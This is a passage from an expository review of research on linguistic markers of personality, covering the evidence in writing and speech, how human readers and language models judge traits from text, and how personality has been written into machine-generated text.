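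Even that result is fragile because sentence length depends on punctuation. Open students wrote longer sentences on average, yet they also used slightly more full stops and question marks, which should have made their sentences shorter. This may be because students typed strings like "..." and "???", which add punctuation marks without adding sentences, or because a few students barely punctuated. A 766-word essay with 40 sentences averages 19 words per sentence, but the same essay with four full stops averages 192. A handful of such essays could shift the correlation without reflecting how most students write.

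Words per sentence is also a crude measure of grammatical complexity. "I went out and I met Sam and we ate" and "The friend whom I met for lunch yesterday was Sam" both have ten words, but the first joins three simple clauses and the second places one clause inside another. Oberlander and Gill report that extraverts used more co-ordination (joining words or clauses with conjunctions such as "and"). If introverts more often place one clause inside another, the two groups could write sentences of equal length but different structure.

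*Pushing on Personality Detection from Verbal Behavior* (2022) used measures from information theory to estimate the complexity of word forms and grammar, and found that texts by extraverts were less complex on average than texts by introverts. But these measures, along with readability, played only a minor role in predicting personality, and emotion words and vocabulary were more useful. It is plausible but not established that introverts write slightly more complex sentences, and there is even less evidence for the other four traits.

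### Articles, long words and openness

An article almost always introduces a noun, so a text with many articles tends to name things rather than refer to them with pronouns. Heylighen and Dewaele built a measure of formality on this contrast, which Mairesse and colleagues describe. It uses the percentage of words in each class:

F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

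A score of 50 means the two groups of words are equally common. "The manager of the shop refused a refund" scores high because a stranger can understand it, while "She just said no" scores low because the reader has to know who "she" is and what she was asked. Heylighen and Dewaele found that introverts and people with more education were more formal in this sense.

Oberlander and Gill tested whether extraverts use less formal language in the e-mails, which totalled about 65,000 words. A program labelled each word's part of speech, and they compared writers who scored more than one standard deviation above or below average on a trait. Extraverts did not use significantly more pronouns, verbs or adverbs than introverts, or significantly fewer nouns, adjectives or prepositions. Their published frequencies give a formality score of about 47.9 for extraverts and 45.6 for introverts, so extraverts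 were more formal, the opposite of what Heylighen and Dewaele would predict. These scores leave out articles, which the study's word classes do not separate. Neurotic writers seemed less formal than calm ones, scoring 45.7 compared with 48.5.

These groups were very small, with 11 extraverts, four introverts, six neurotic writers and nine calm ones. The significance tests counted words rather than people, so one writer with unusual habits could produce a significant result. *Language With Character* (Oberlander and Gill, 2006), a later analysis of e-mails, found little evidence that either trait affected formality in this way. Extraverts preferred adjectives and calm writers preferred adverbs, both contrary to the predictions.

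The link between word length and openness is better supported. In the meta-analysis, long words correlate with openness more strongly than any other category, at .09, and articles correlate at .08. Open people also use slightly fewer pronouns. In the student essays, openness correlated .10 with words over six letters and .11 with articles. The six-letter cutoff is arbitrary, since it counts common words like "because" and misses rarer ones like "ennui", but other measures gave similar results. Openness correlated .15 with average word length, .11 with the age at which children typically learn the words, and −.17 with how familiar the words are.

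Open people's writing seems more informational than formal, with more about things and ideas and less about themselves. Prepositions count towards formality but correlate only .02 with openness in the pooled data, and open students swore slightly more in their essays than other students did. Articles are a less specific marker of openness than long words, because people low in extraversion or neuroticism also use slightly more articles.

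Education could explain part of the link, since educated people may score higher on openness and know more long words. To produce the pooled correlation of .09 by itself, education would have to correlate about .30 with both openness and the use of long words (.30 × .30 = .09). Education cannot easily explain the result in the essays, because all the writers were university students. Age is also an unlikely explanation for that result, since most of the students were presumably close in age, and the Facebook study that dominates the pooled data controlled for age. But students with the same amount of schooling can differ in verbal ability and in how much they read, and either could lead to both longer words and higher openness scores.

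In their meta-analysis, Koutsoumpis and colleagues tested whether the correlations changed with the average age of the participants, the formality of the language and other features of the samples. The links between openness and long words or articles were not among the ten that changed most with any of these features. This suggests that the links are fairly general, but education or verbal ability could still explain them, because a correlation due to either could be equally strong in young and old samples.

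Topic probably matters too, because the students could write about anything. Those high in openness wrote more about music and religion and less about home, friends and especially school, which correlated at −.20 with openness. School alone could account for the link between openness and long words only if school words and long words correlated at −.50 (−.20 × −.50 = .10). That seems unlikely, since "college", "student" and "homework" are long words. Several topics together could still explain a good part of the link.

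Researchers can't remove the influence of topic just by leaving topic words out of the analysis. In one analysis of the e-mails, Gill dropped categories like sport and school so that they could not serve as markers. But someone who writes about a football match will still use articles, pronouns and long words at different rates from someone who writes about a novel. A better test would give everyone the same subject and measure their verbal ability.

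## Do the links hold in speech as well as in writing?

Some of the links hold in speech, but the evidence is much more limited than for writing. People high in neuroticism seem to use more negative emotion words in both speech and writing. "I" is a less specific marker of neuroticism in conversation, because extraverts also seem to use it more there. There is little evidence about hedging in speech, and sentence length is hard to define for spoken language.

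### Recording everyday talk

Mehl, Gosling and Pennebaker (2006), in *Personality in its natural habitat*, studied how people talk when no researcher is in the room. They asked 96 college students to wear an audio recorder for two days. The device, called the Electronically Activated Recorder, recorded 30 seconds of sound about five times an hour, or roughly an hour per student, and the students couldn't tell when it was on. Assistants transcribed what the students said, and LIWC counted the words. The students could erase anything they wanted to keep private, but they almost never did.

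In a study of 96 students' speech, extraverted students talked more and agreeable students swore less. Many of the links seemed to differ between men and women. Extraverts did not use more positive emotion words, and neurotic students did not use more negative ones, but a study this small could easily miss links as weak as those in writing.

A later study by Tackman, Baranski and colleagues, *‘Personality in Its Natural Habitat’ Revisited* (2020), used the same method with 462 adults aged 24 to 94. It pooled recordings from four groups: volunteers in a meditation trial, partners of breast cancer patients, people who had recently separated from a spouse, and healthy older adults. The recordings captured about 2,800 words per person. The researchers could compare 20 links from the student study, and eight of them appeared again. None of the gender differences they re-examined reappeared. Across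 all the traits and behaviours they tested, 5% of the gender differences were significant, which is the share expected by chance.

The larger study is more reliable than the first, but the researchers deliberately kept the differences between its four groups in the data, so a correlation can arise because one group is both more neurotic and more talkative than another. For example, recently separated people wore the recorder for up to six days and were probably more distressed than average. This might help explain why neurotic people spoke more words in the pooled data, whereas neurotic students had spoken fewer. Age could have a similar effect, since the groups' average ages ranged from 34 to 76.

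### Where speech and writing differ most

The supplement to *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* compares 21 written samples with four spoken ones, which include both sets of recordings. The table shows some of the largest differences. The correlations are corrected for unreliable questionnaires, with 95% intervals in brackets. The signs are again reversed for neuroticism.

| Link | Writing | Speech |
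|---|---|---|
| Total words and extraversion | .03 (.02 to .04) | .23 (.16 to .30) |
| Total words and agreeableness | .01 (−.01 to .03) | .11 (.03 to .18) |
| "We" and conscientiousness | .03 (.00 to .06) | .15 (.08 to .22) |
| Anger words and neuroticism | .06 (.03 to .08) | .13 (.01 to .26) |
| Words about the body and neuroticism | .04 (.02 to .07) | .15 (.06 to .25) |
| Hesitations ("er", "um") and neuroticism | .01 (−.01 to .02) | −.15 (−.26 to −.04) |

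The clearest difference between speech and writing is in how much extraverts say. They say more words in recordings of daily life because they spend more of the day talking, whereas an essay task gives everyone the same 20 minutes. Total word count is therefore a good marker of extraversion in speech, but it mostly measures sociability rather than style.

The other differences are less certain. For each comparison, the supplement lists only the ten best-supported differences from 260 possible pairings of a word category with a trait. Even if speech and writing did not differ, about 13 of 260 tests would be significant at the 5% level. The largest differences in a long list also tend to be overestimates.

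The figure for anger words also depends heavily on one small sample. When Koutsoumpis and colleagues replaced the recorded students' talk with their essays, leaving three spoken samples, the correlation in speech rose from .13 to .20 (interval .12 to .27). The intervals for speech and writing overlap in the first analysis but not in the second. Anger words probably go with neuroticism in speech, but it is uncertain whether the link is stronger than in writing. The result for hesitations is odd, since one would expect anxious speakers to say "um" more, and it needs replication.

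### "I" and negative emotion words in conversation

Mehl, Robbins and Holleran (2012), in *How Taking a Word for a Word Can Be Problematic*, compared students' private writing with their recorded talk. Of the 96 students, 90 wrote essays, each spending 20 minutes alone in a cubicle typing whatever came to mind. The researchers expected neuroticism to show in the essays, because it mostly involves private feelings, and extraversion to show in conversation, because it involves public behaviour.

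| Measure | Talk, extraversion | Talk, neuroticism | Essays, extraversion | Essays, neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total words | .31 | −.22 | .11 | −.02 |
| Verbal immediacy | .24 | .00 | −.06 | .24 |
| Negative emotion words | −.01 | .06 | −.12 | .27 |
| Positive emotion words | .05 | .13 | .03 | −.22 |

Verbal immediacy is a score for personal, here-and-now language. It rises with the use of "I", present-tense verbs and discrepancy words such as "should", and falls with the use of articles and long words. A high score was associated with neuroticism in the essays and with extraversion in conversation. Mehl and colleagues suggest that this kind of language helps people work through feelings when alone and hold others' attention in company.

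The score combines five measures, so it can't isolate the use of "I". But the larger recorder study measured "I" separately and found that extraverts used it more, with a correlation of .14 (.05 to .23), compared with an average of .01 in writing. Tackman and colleagues also found the familiar link between "I" and neuroticism. So a high rate of "I" in conversation could be a sign of either extraversion or neuroticism.

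In the two recorder studies, the correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was .06 in the students' talk and .23 (.13 to .31) in the adults'. These results are compatible, because with 90 students the true value could lie anywhere from about −.15 to .26. Differences between the four groups may have made the adult figure somewhat too high, but it still makes it unlikely that the link exists only in private writing.

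Negative emotion words are no more specific to neuroticism in speech than in writing. In the adults' speech, they correlated −.18 with conscientiousness, and less conscientious adults also swore more and used more anger words. In both speech and writing, the students who swore more were less agreeable, and those who used more anger words were less conscientious.

Positive emotion words are a weaker marker of extraversion in speech than in writing. Neither recorder study found that extraverts used them more, although the average correlation across mostly written samples is .06. The extraverted adults laughed more and expressed more affection. Writers have to put pleasure into words, but speakers can also show it by laughing, which LIWC doesn't count.

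### Is it the speaking or the audience?

Recorded talk differs from a private essay in that it is spoken, someone else is listening, and the subject is whatever comes up. A diary study by Kaplan, Arconada Alvarez and colleagues (2025), *Fabla*, separates speech from the other two differences. It asked 87 students to keep a diary for two weeks, speaking into a phone app in one week and typing in the other, in random order. The questions were the same in both weeks, and the students mostly answered at home.

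Participants' spoken entries averaged 469 words, compared with 142 for typed entries. The typed entries had a higher rate of "I" (11.6% against 10.0%) and of negative emotion words (1.4% against 0.8%), and a lower rate of "we" (0.6% against 1.1%). Comparing one person's voice messages with another's e-mails could therefore mislead, even if both people were describing their day.

Students who used "I" a lot when speaking tended to use it a lot when typing. The correlation between speech and typing was .47 for "I" and .38 for negative emotion words. The correlations between recorded talk and private essays were lower, at .18 for negative emotion words and .08 for verbal immediacy. Short texts can't easily explain the gap, since the typed diaries contained fewer words per student than the essays. The audience and the task therefore seem to matter more than whether people speak or type, though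 this compares two studies that used different versions of LIWC.

The diaries are less useful for testing the links with personality, because with about 73 students each correlation is uncertain by more than .20 in either direction. The rate of "I" correlated .07 with neuroticism in speech and −.09 in typing. For negative emotion words, the correlations were .22 in speech and .08 in typing, and the difference was not significant.

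Kaplan and colleagues found a larger difference for depression, which correlated .29 with negative emotion words in the spoken diaries and .00 in the typed ones. The correlation in the spoken diaries was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The typed entries may also have been too short to measure well how often people use negative emotion words, since a rate of 1.4% gives only about two such words in 142.

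### Hedging and sentence length

Tentative words have had no comparable test in speech. In the meta-analysis, their link with introversion is not among the ten links that differ most between speech and writing, or between live and delayed exchanges. This is slight evidence that the link holds in speech, but with only four spoken samples, the meta-analysis could easily have missed a change in a correlation as small as −.07.

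Sentence length is hard to measure in speech because speakers don't produce full stops, so the transcriber has to decide where each sentence ends. "I went home and I had dinner and then Sam called" could be transcribed as one sentence or three, which would change the average number of words per sentence. Tackman and colleagues left this measure out for that reason, treating it as specific to written language. A researcher could count words per clause or per speaking turn instead, but the results would not be comparable with those from essays.

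### Formality, live exchange and dictionary version

The meta-analysis also compares informal language, such as social media posts and everyday talk, with more careful language. Only two of the self-report samples were formal, like a job interview or a student assignment, so the researchers merged them with a middle group. "We" correlated .11 (.06 to .16) with agreeableness in the merged group but only .03 (−.01 to .07) in informal language. By contrast, the link between anger words and low conscientiousness is stronger in informal language, so neither kind of language shows consistently stronger links to personality.

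Live exchanges give results similar to those for speech. Total word count correlated .17 (.03 to .32) with extraversion in live exchanges and .03 in delayed communication. Words about time, such as "until" and "season", correlated .00 (−.05 to .05) with conscientiousness in live exchanges and .10 (.09 to .11) in delayed communication. But only four samples came from live exchanges, too few to separate the effect of speaking from the effect of having someone reply.

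A link can even differ in direction between versions of LIWC. Words of agreement, such as "yes" and "OK", correlated with extraversion at .06 (.04 to .08) in samples analyzed with LIWC2007 and at −.05 (−.09 to −.01) in those analyzed with LIWC2015. The dictionary may not be the cause, because researchers applied each version to different people and different kinds of text.

The correlation between extraversion and the use of "we" rises by about .004 for each additional year in a sample's average age, which would add .12 between samples averaging 20 and 50. Perhaps sociable older people more often talk about a spouse or family, but the estimate comes from comparing whole samples, which differ in many ways besides age.

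The link between "I" and neuroticism is not among the ten largest differences for any of these features. The link between negative emotion words and neuroticism is among them only because it is weaker in newer studies. Both links may be fairly stable, but with correlations of only about .10, a change too small to make the top ten could still matter.

### Languages that drop pronouns

The recorder and diary studies all took place in the United States. Some of the research on how the use of "I" relates to distress and to narcissism also included German speakers, but German, like English, requires a subject pronoun in most sentences. Spanish, Italian and Japanese speakers often leave the pronoun out. In Spanish, "I hate moving house" is normally "odio mudarme", where the ending of "odio" shows that the subject is "I".

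This changes what an "I" rate measures. The invented passage about moving house from the first section could read in Spanish:

> Odio mudarme. Mi hermana dice que el piso nuevo es precioso, y quizá tenga razón. No me da pena irme, pero me preocupan los vecinos. Quizás les caiga bien. Supongo que ya veremos.

The English version has an "I" rate of 15%. The Spanish version has 33 words and never uses "yo", the word for "I". It uses "mi" and "me" as separate words three times in total, which gives a rate of 9%. Another five words refer to the writer through a verb ending or an attached pronoun ("odio", "mudarme", "irme", "caiga" and "supongo"), and including them raises the rate to 24%. That count requires judgement, because "caiga" can also refer to someone else.

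Spanish speakers often add "yo" for emphasis or contrast, as in "yo odio mudarme", which is closer to "I, for one, hate moving house". A high rate of "yo" might therefore reflect assertiveness or disagreement more than attention to oneself. Neurotic Spanish speakers could also refer to themselves more than other people do without using "yo" more often. A fair test of the English finding in Spanish would have to count verb endings as well as pronouns.

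## Do readers judge personality by the words that actually reveal it?

Readers rely only partly on the words that reveal personality. They correctly take frequent use of "I" as a sign of neuroticism, but give it far more weight than its weak link with self-reports justifies. They misread some other words entirely. For example, they judge writers who hedge a lot to be conscientious, although those writers rate themselves as slightly less conscientious than average. Programs that judge personality from text often seem to match self-reports better than human readers do, but how closely they match depends heavily on the text.

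### Valid cues and cues that readers use

Cue validity is the correlation between how often a writer uses a word and the writer's own trait score. Cue utilization is the correlation between how often the writer uses the word and other people's judgement of the writer. Both terms come from Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people cannot see a trait directly and infer it from visible cues. A word can have one property without the other. For example, people who use "we" more describe themselves as slightly more extraverted and agreeable, but observers' ratings of these traits are unrelated to "we" (correlations of −.01 and .00).

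The correlations with self-reports in the earlier sections all measure cue validity. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* has much less data on cue utilization, with five samples totaling 1,637 people. More than half of them (942) come from one sample, in which only one observer rated each person. Some samples consist of speech, so the observers may also have reacted to voices. These are uncorrected correlations from the supplement, again with the signs reversed for neuroticism.

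| Word category and trait | Self-report | Observer report |
|---|---|---|
| "I" and neuroticism | .09 | .24 |
| Negative emotion words and neuroticism | .11 | .17 |
| Negative emotion words and agreeableness | −.08 | −.29 |
| Negative emotion words and extraversion | −.03 | .11 |
| Swearing and agreeableness | −.09 | −.32 |
| Swearing and extraversion | .02 | .16 |
| Tentative words and conscientiousness | −.05 | .11 |
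| Tentative words and openness | .01 | .13 |
| Words over six letters and openness | .09 | .07 |
| Words over six letters and conscientiousness | .02 | .16 |

The strongest correlations between word use and personality are two to three times larger for observers' ratings than for self-reports. After correction for measurement error in the questionnaires, they range from .18 to .39 for observers, compared with .08 to .14 for self-reports. Together, the LIWC categories explain 38.5% of the variation in observers' ratings (24.2% without the correction), compared with 5.1% for self-reports.

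This does not mean observers see personality more clearly than the writers do. When observers know a person only through a text, its words partly determine their ratings. Self-reports and observer ratings agreed poorly in the two samples with figures for both. The correlations were .21 to .41 for the recorded students, who each had six raters, and .03 to .13 in the sample with one observer per person. Informants' ratings agreed with self-reports much better in the study by Zola and colleagues.

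The observer figures are also imprecise. The corrected correlation between swearing and agreeableness is −.39, with a 95% interval from −.71 to −.07. For agreeableness, the share of variation explained rises from 39% to 64% when the calculation also includes LIWC's broader categories, which largely overlap with the narrow ones. Still, the gap between observers and self-reports is too wide for this imprecision to account for it.

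Observers seem to respond mainly to content. Content words explain about six times as much variation as function words do in observers' ratings, and about three times as much in self-reports. Neuroticism is a partial exception, since function words explain more of the variation in observers' ratings of it than of any other trait, probably because of the word "I".

### Where readers go wrong

Observers rate people who hedge as more conscientious and more open. Words like "perhaps" may sound careful and thoughtful, as they do in scholarly prose. Observers do not take hedging for anxiety, since tentative words correlate .00 with observer-rated neuroticism. Observers also rate people who use long words as more open and, to a greater degree, more conscientious. Those writers describe themselves as more open but hardly more conscientious.

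Negative emotion words mislead observers about extraversion. People who use them more describe themselves as very slightly less extraverted, but observers rate them as more extraverted. Observers also give higher extraversion ratings to people who use more positive emotion words, anger words and swear words, so they may take any strong feeling as a sign of an outgoing person.

Of the 260 possible links between a word category and a trait, only 20 are statistically significant, point the same way and reach at least .05 after correction in both kinds of report. Koutsoumpis and colleagues call these the "kernel of truth". The supplement to *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* lists them:

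- **Neuroticism:** more "I", pronouns overall, anxiety words, sadness words and negations, and fewer articles.
- **Agreeableness:** more positive emotion words, and less swearing and fewer anger and negative emotion words.
- **Conscientiousness:** less swearing and fewer anger, negative emotion and body words.
- **Extraversion:** more positive emotion words and more words about friends and sex.
- **Openness:** more words in total, more long words and fewer words about time.

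The best-known marker, negative emotion words for neuroticism, is missing from the list. Observers' ratings of neuroticism rise with the use of these words, but the samples differ so much that the interval for the corrected correlation runs from −.09 to .60. With only five observer samples, some real overlaps will have failed the test, so the true number is probably higher than 20.

### How accurate are readers?

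A reader could use several poor cues and still judge personality well by understanding what the writer says. Tskhay and Rule (2014), in *Perceptions of personality in text-based media and OSN*, tested accuracy directly by pooling 30 studies in which strangers judged people from their writing or social network profiles. In all, 1,268 judges rated 3,599 people. Nine studies used text alone.

The table shows how closely readers of text agreed with each other and with the writer's trait score, which was usually a self-report. The figures are nearly equal to correlations (r) at this size. For comparison, the last column gives values calculated from the meta-analysis of LIWC categories.

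| Trait | Agreement among readers | Accuracy (95% interval) | Most that word categories could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .30 | .33 (.01 to .65) | .09 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .11 (.01 to .20) | .11 |
| Openness | .21 | .07 (−.05 to .19) | .10 |
| Neuroticism | .21 | .07 (−.02 to .16) | .08 |
| Agreeableness | .26 | .03 (−.07 to .12) | .10 |

The calculation assumes that readers' ratings are related to the trait only through the LIWC categories. Accuracy is then the product of three numbers: how well the categories predict the self-report, how well they predict the readers' ratings, and how closely the readers' weighting of the categories matches the best weighting. For neuroticism, the categories explain 3.2% of the variation in self-reports and 18.1% of the variation in observers' ratings, before correction. Even with a perfect match, accuracy would be

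√.032 × √.181 × 1 = .08

Readers therefore cannot judge personality accurately from word categories alone, however sensibly they use them. They seem to judge extraversion from text better than word categories would allow, possibly because they understand a sentence like "everyone came back to mine afterwards", which contains no obvious marker. But the nine studies' results for extraversion vary so much that the true average accuracy could be close to zero or above .60.

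Readers agree with each other about how agreeable a writer is, but their judgments are almost unrelated to how writers describe themselves. Readers probably all react to swearing and anger, which are much less closely related to agreeableness than they suppose. Some of the mismatch may come from the writers' self-descriptions, since people may not admit to being disagreeable.

Readers judged every trait slightly more accurately from profiles than from text, with accuracy for profiles ranging from .11 for neuroticism to .42 for extraversion. The differences were not significant, and profiles usually include photographs, so these results don't show that people reveal more through their writing in profiles.

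### Programs that predict personality

Programs can count every word and learn how much weight to give it. *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?* (Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues, 2021) pooled 23 studies that estimated the Big Five from computed features of text. The average correlations with questionnaire scores ranged from .26 for agreeableness and neuroticism to .30 for openness.

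These averages combine very different results, and differences between the studies, rather than chance, account for 97% to 99% of the variation. One study of 376 people reported correlations of .58 to .78, while another, with 3,731 people, found none above .05. Correlations were higher on average in studies that trained a model to combine the features (.42 to .58) than in the rest (.21 to .25), but only four studies did this. Conference papers also reported higher correlations (.37 to .50) than journal articles (.22 to .25). Moreno and colleagues found little sign of publication bias in their statistical tests, but the gap between conference papers and journals is a reason to treat the highest figures with caution.

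Moreno and colleagues call the averages promising because different questionnaires for the same trait often correlate below .50. This comparison is generous to the programs because questionnaires can disagree when they define a trait differently, and because people who know the writer agree with self-reports much better than the programs do.

### Language models as readers

A language model can judge personality from a text without training on people's personality scores, which researchers call zero-shot prediction. In Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, seven commercial models scored the Big Five from streams of thought and daily video diaries. Their scores agreed with self-reports about as well as other people's ratings typically do, or better. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental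 health, so the models were not just matching how people fill in questionnaires.

The average of the seven models agreed best with self-reports. Averaging helps because models make partly different errors. If each of seven models correlated .30 with self-reports and .65 with each of the others, their average would correlate

.30 × √(7 / (1 + 6 × .65)) = .36

Colin Vize, one of the researchers, makes too broad a claim when he says in the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* that AI can "reliably uncover personality traits from everyday language". Models have done much worse on other everyday language. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model on interviews with American adults about their daily lives and about good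 and bad experiences. The 518 usable interviews averaged nearly 3,000 words, but no correlation between the models' scores and self-reports exceeded .27. The models also gave too few low scores, especially for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), the correlation for GPT-4.1 Mini was .25 for conscientiousness, .13 for agreeableness, .07 for neuroticism, .04 for extraversion and .02 for openness. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help. Models that the researchers trained on the interviews did better on some traits, but their correlations were also all below .26.

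The errors were systematic. When GPT-4.1 Mini scored 50 of the interviews three times, its trait scores were very consistent (.81 to 1.00), and different models agreed with each other fairly well (.54 to .76). Like human readers' judgments of agreeableness, the models' scores largely agreed with each other but did not match the self-reports.

The interview results may understate how well models can judge personality. Before scoring the transcripts, Zhu and colleagues deleted common English words using a standard list that includes "I", "me", "my" and "not", so the models had to judge neuroticism without "I", its best-known function word. The questionnaire also had only two questions per trait. If its reliability was .50, correcting for that would raise the correlation for conscientiousness from .25 to .35, but the one for extraversion only from .04 to .06. And everyone answered the same questions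 about emotional events, so their choice of topic could reveal less about their personality.

Other tests of zero-shot models have also been discouraging. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and four small open models could tell if an essay, Facebook update or Reddit post showed a given trait. No combination of model and prompt was reliable across the traits. When the prompt described the trait in detail, the models reported it too often. The paper also reviews an experiment with 155 Czech participants, in which human raters judged personality from short letters better than GPT-4 did.

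How the text is elicited may affect accuracy as much as the model does. In another experiment that Di Cursi and colleagues review, 600 Americans chatted with GPT-4, which then estimated their traits. The estimates correlated about .44 with questionnaire scores when the chatbot set out to assess personality, and were least accurate when it acted as a neutral assistant. People who are asked about their personality partly give their questionnaire answers in their own words, so accurate estimates from those chats are weak evidence about markers in ordinary writing.

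### Which words does a model's judgement depend on?

In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) tested this by hiding words. They kept function words, emotion words, words about thinking, and punctuation, and replaced everything else with underscores. "I hate my chemistry class" would become something like "I hate my _". If a model judges the masked text as well as it judges the full text, the remaining words are enough for its judgement.

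Their main test used GPT-5.4 mini and 2,468 of the student essays that Pennebaker and King began collecting. The masking left about 70% of the words in place. The model labelled each writer high or low on each trait, and the table gives the correlations between its labels and those from the writers' questionnaires.

| Trait | Full essay | Masked essay |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .17 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | .22 | .12 |
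| Extraversion | .19 | .15 |
| Agreeableness | .15 | .15 |
| Neuroticism | .12 | .08 |

Dividing people into high and low discards information and lowers the correlations. If both sets of labels came from normally distributed scores split at the median, a correlation of .22 between labels would correspond to about .34 between the scores. The results are therefore roughly in line with those of earlier programs. But the essays have been public for years, so the model may have been trained on them.

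Judgements of conscientiousness lost nearly half of their accuracy, so they probably depended on topics such as work and study. Judgements of agreeableness and openness stayed almost as accurate as before. This fits agreeableness, whose strongest markers are words for anger and positive emotion, but it is more surprising for openness, since open students chose different topics. The test doesn't separate the effects of the remaining words, so it can't show whether the model relied on "I", emotion words or something else. Neuroticism was again the hardest trait to judge, even though its best-known markers were still in the text.

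The type of text made a large difference. In 226 introductions that graduate students posted to a course forum, GPT-4o mini's labels for extraversion correlated .23 with the questionnaire before masking and .06 after, so the model probably relied on hobbies and other activities. Single Facebook updates, averaging 17 words, revealed very little. Across five models and two prompts, only four of 50 correlations were significant, and chance would produce two or three. None of the models, which ranged from GPT-4o mini (2024) to GPT-5.4 mini (2026), was consistently better than the others.

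Harbison and Goel also had GPT-4o mini explain its extraversion labels for the introductions. Half of the explanations cited style or emotion rather than topic. This share rose to 68% when the prompt told the model to prioritize linguistic evidence, but the type of explanation did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Such explanations are weak evidence of which words a model bases its judgments on. A more direct test would correlate the model's ratings with the rate of each word category, as Koutsoumpis and colleagues did for human observers.

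## What would it mean for a marker to carry over to a model, and how is that tested?

A marker carries over to a language model if it relates to personality in the model's text as it does in people's. As the trait increases, the word's frequency should change in the same direction and by a similar amount, and it should not change with traits it is unrelated to in people. This is hard to test because most model studies compare a very high level of a trait with a very low one, whereas human studies include everyone in between. That difference alone can double a correlation.

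### PERSONAGE: markers written in as rules

The simplest way to get a marker into machine-written text is to program it in. François Mairesse and Marilyn Walker, who also worked on the analysis of 2,479 student essays, did this with a program that recommends and compares New York restaurants. Mairesse and Walker (2007), in *PERSONAGE*, began with extraversion. They collected published findings, such as introverts' more frequent use of tentative words, and turned them into 29 settings. The program builds each recommendation in stages:

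1. It chooses how many facts about the restaurant to mention, and whether to favour good or bad ones.
2. It picks a sentence pattern for the main claim, with or without "I".
3. It joins the facts into longer or shorter sentences.
4. It inserts hedges ("sort of"), hesitations ("err"), tag questions or exclamation marks.
5. It swaps some words for rarer or more common synonyms.

Mairesse and Walker, in *Towards Personality-Based User Adaptation*, extended the program to all five traits and 67 settings. The introverted settings produced "Chimichurri Grill isn't as bad as the others." The extraverted ones produced a paragraph that begins "I am sure you would like Chimichurri Grill, you know" and goes on to cover the food, the waiters, the location and the price.

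Two or three judges rated the speaker of each utterance from 1 to 7 on a short personality questionnaire. The table counts an utterance as recognized if its average rating fell on the intended side of 4. The neuroticism ratings are the published emotional stability ratings with the scale reversed.

| Trait | Average rating, low version | Average rating, high version | Recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
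| Extraversion | 2.96 | 5.98 | 91% |
| Neuroticism | 2.04 | 4.71 | 90% |
| Agreeableness | 3.41 | 5.66 | 85% |
| Conscientiousness | 3.71 | 5.53 | 80% |
| Openness | 2.89 | 4.21 | 73% |

The judges had an easier task than ordinary readers would. They were researchers who had studied lists of adjectives for each trait, and they read contrasting versions of the same recommendation together before rating them.

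The high and low versions differ in dozens of ways at once, so comparing their ratings can't isolate which settings mattered. To test individual settings, the judges also rated utterances with random settings. Exclamation marks correlated .34 with perceived extraversion, positive content .49 with agreeableness, and "err" .22 with neuroticism. Neither self-references nor softening hedges such as "sort of" had a significant correlation at the 1% level. With 160 random utterances for most traits, correlations of up to about .20 could have missed that threshold. The program also changed "I" only in the main claim and a few inserted phrases, so self-reference varied little.

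PERSONAGE shows that readers recognize a personality deliberately written into a text. It can't show that the markers are true of people, since the program has no personality and the judges may share the stereotypes behind its rules. Some of the rules were also doubtful. For example, the 2007 version used "I" more when writing as an extravert, following an early study, but the pooled human data show almost no such link.

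### Where a language model's markers come from

Nobody writes rules into a language model for how an anxious person writes. If a model uses "I" more often when told to write as an anxious person, the pattern must come from its training text or from the prompt.

Training text includes both writing by anxious people and writing about them by novelists and journalists. A model could therefore learn how people with a trait write or how readers expect them to write. These sometimes differ enough to test which one the model has learned. For example, readers expect conscientious people to hedge more, but people who rate themselves as conscientious don't, so a model that hedges more when told to be conscientious is following the readers' stereotype.

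The prompt can supply markers more directly, because the model may repeat words from it. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) gave four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Omni, a trait score from 1 to 5 and a description of the trait. Annotators then highlighted the words that seemed to reveal personality. About 16% of the highlighted patterns came from the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku sometimes named its assigned traits, although the prompt told it not to, and the researchers had to edit those answers.

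Training can also suppress a marker. Most of the models Molchanova and colleagues tested tended to sound low in neuroticism even when the prompt asked for a high score. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, found neuroticism the hardest trait to induce and suggest that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety and anger. A weak link between neuroticism and negative emotion words in model text could therefore mean that the model never learned the link, or that later training suppressed it.

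### Ways of giving a model a trait

The shortest method is a one-line persona instruction. Cho and Cheong describe a common form, "You are a/an X person", where X is the trait. This adds few words for the model to repeat, but doesn't specify how strong the trait should be.

Other prompts specify how strongly the model should express a trait. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, gave models five adjectives for a trait and added "very" for a strong version, "a bit" for a weak one, and nothing for a moderate one. Cho and Cheong used numbers from 0 to 100. In most of their combinations of model and prompt, the assigned number correlated above .85 with the model's score on a personality questionnaire. But the text a model writes may not vary as finely as the scale in the prompt. When Molchanova and colleagues asked for a medium score and the model missed it, the text usually came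 across as high or low instead.

A longer prompt can describe a whole person. *Profile-LLM* (Dai, Shie and colleagues, 2025) uses a profile that covers the character's career, values, hobbies and behaviour. A language model rewrites the profile repeatedly, guided by the versions that have scored best on a multiple-choice personality test. Llama 3.1 8B consistently chose neurotic answers to 16% of the questions with no profile, 43% with a standard description of neuroticism and 87% with the refined profile. A failure to find a marker may therefore be due to a weak prompt. But a detailed profile also supplies topics, so a model given a beekeeper's profile will write about bees whatever personality the profile describes.

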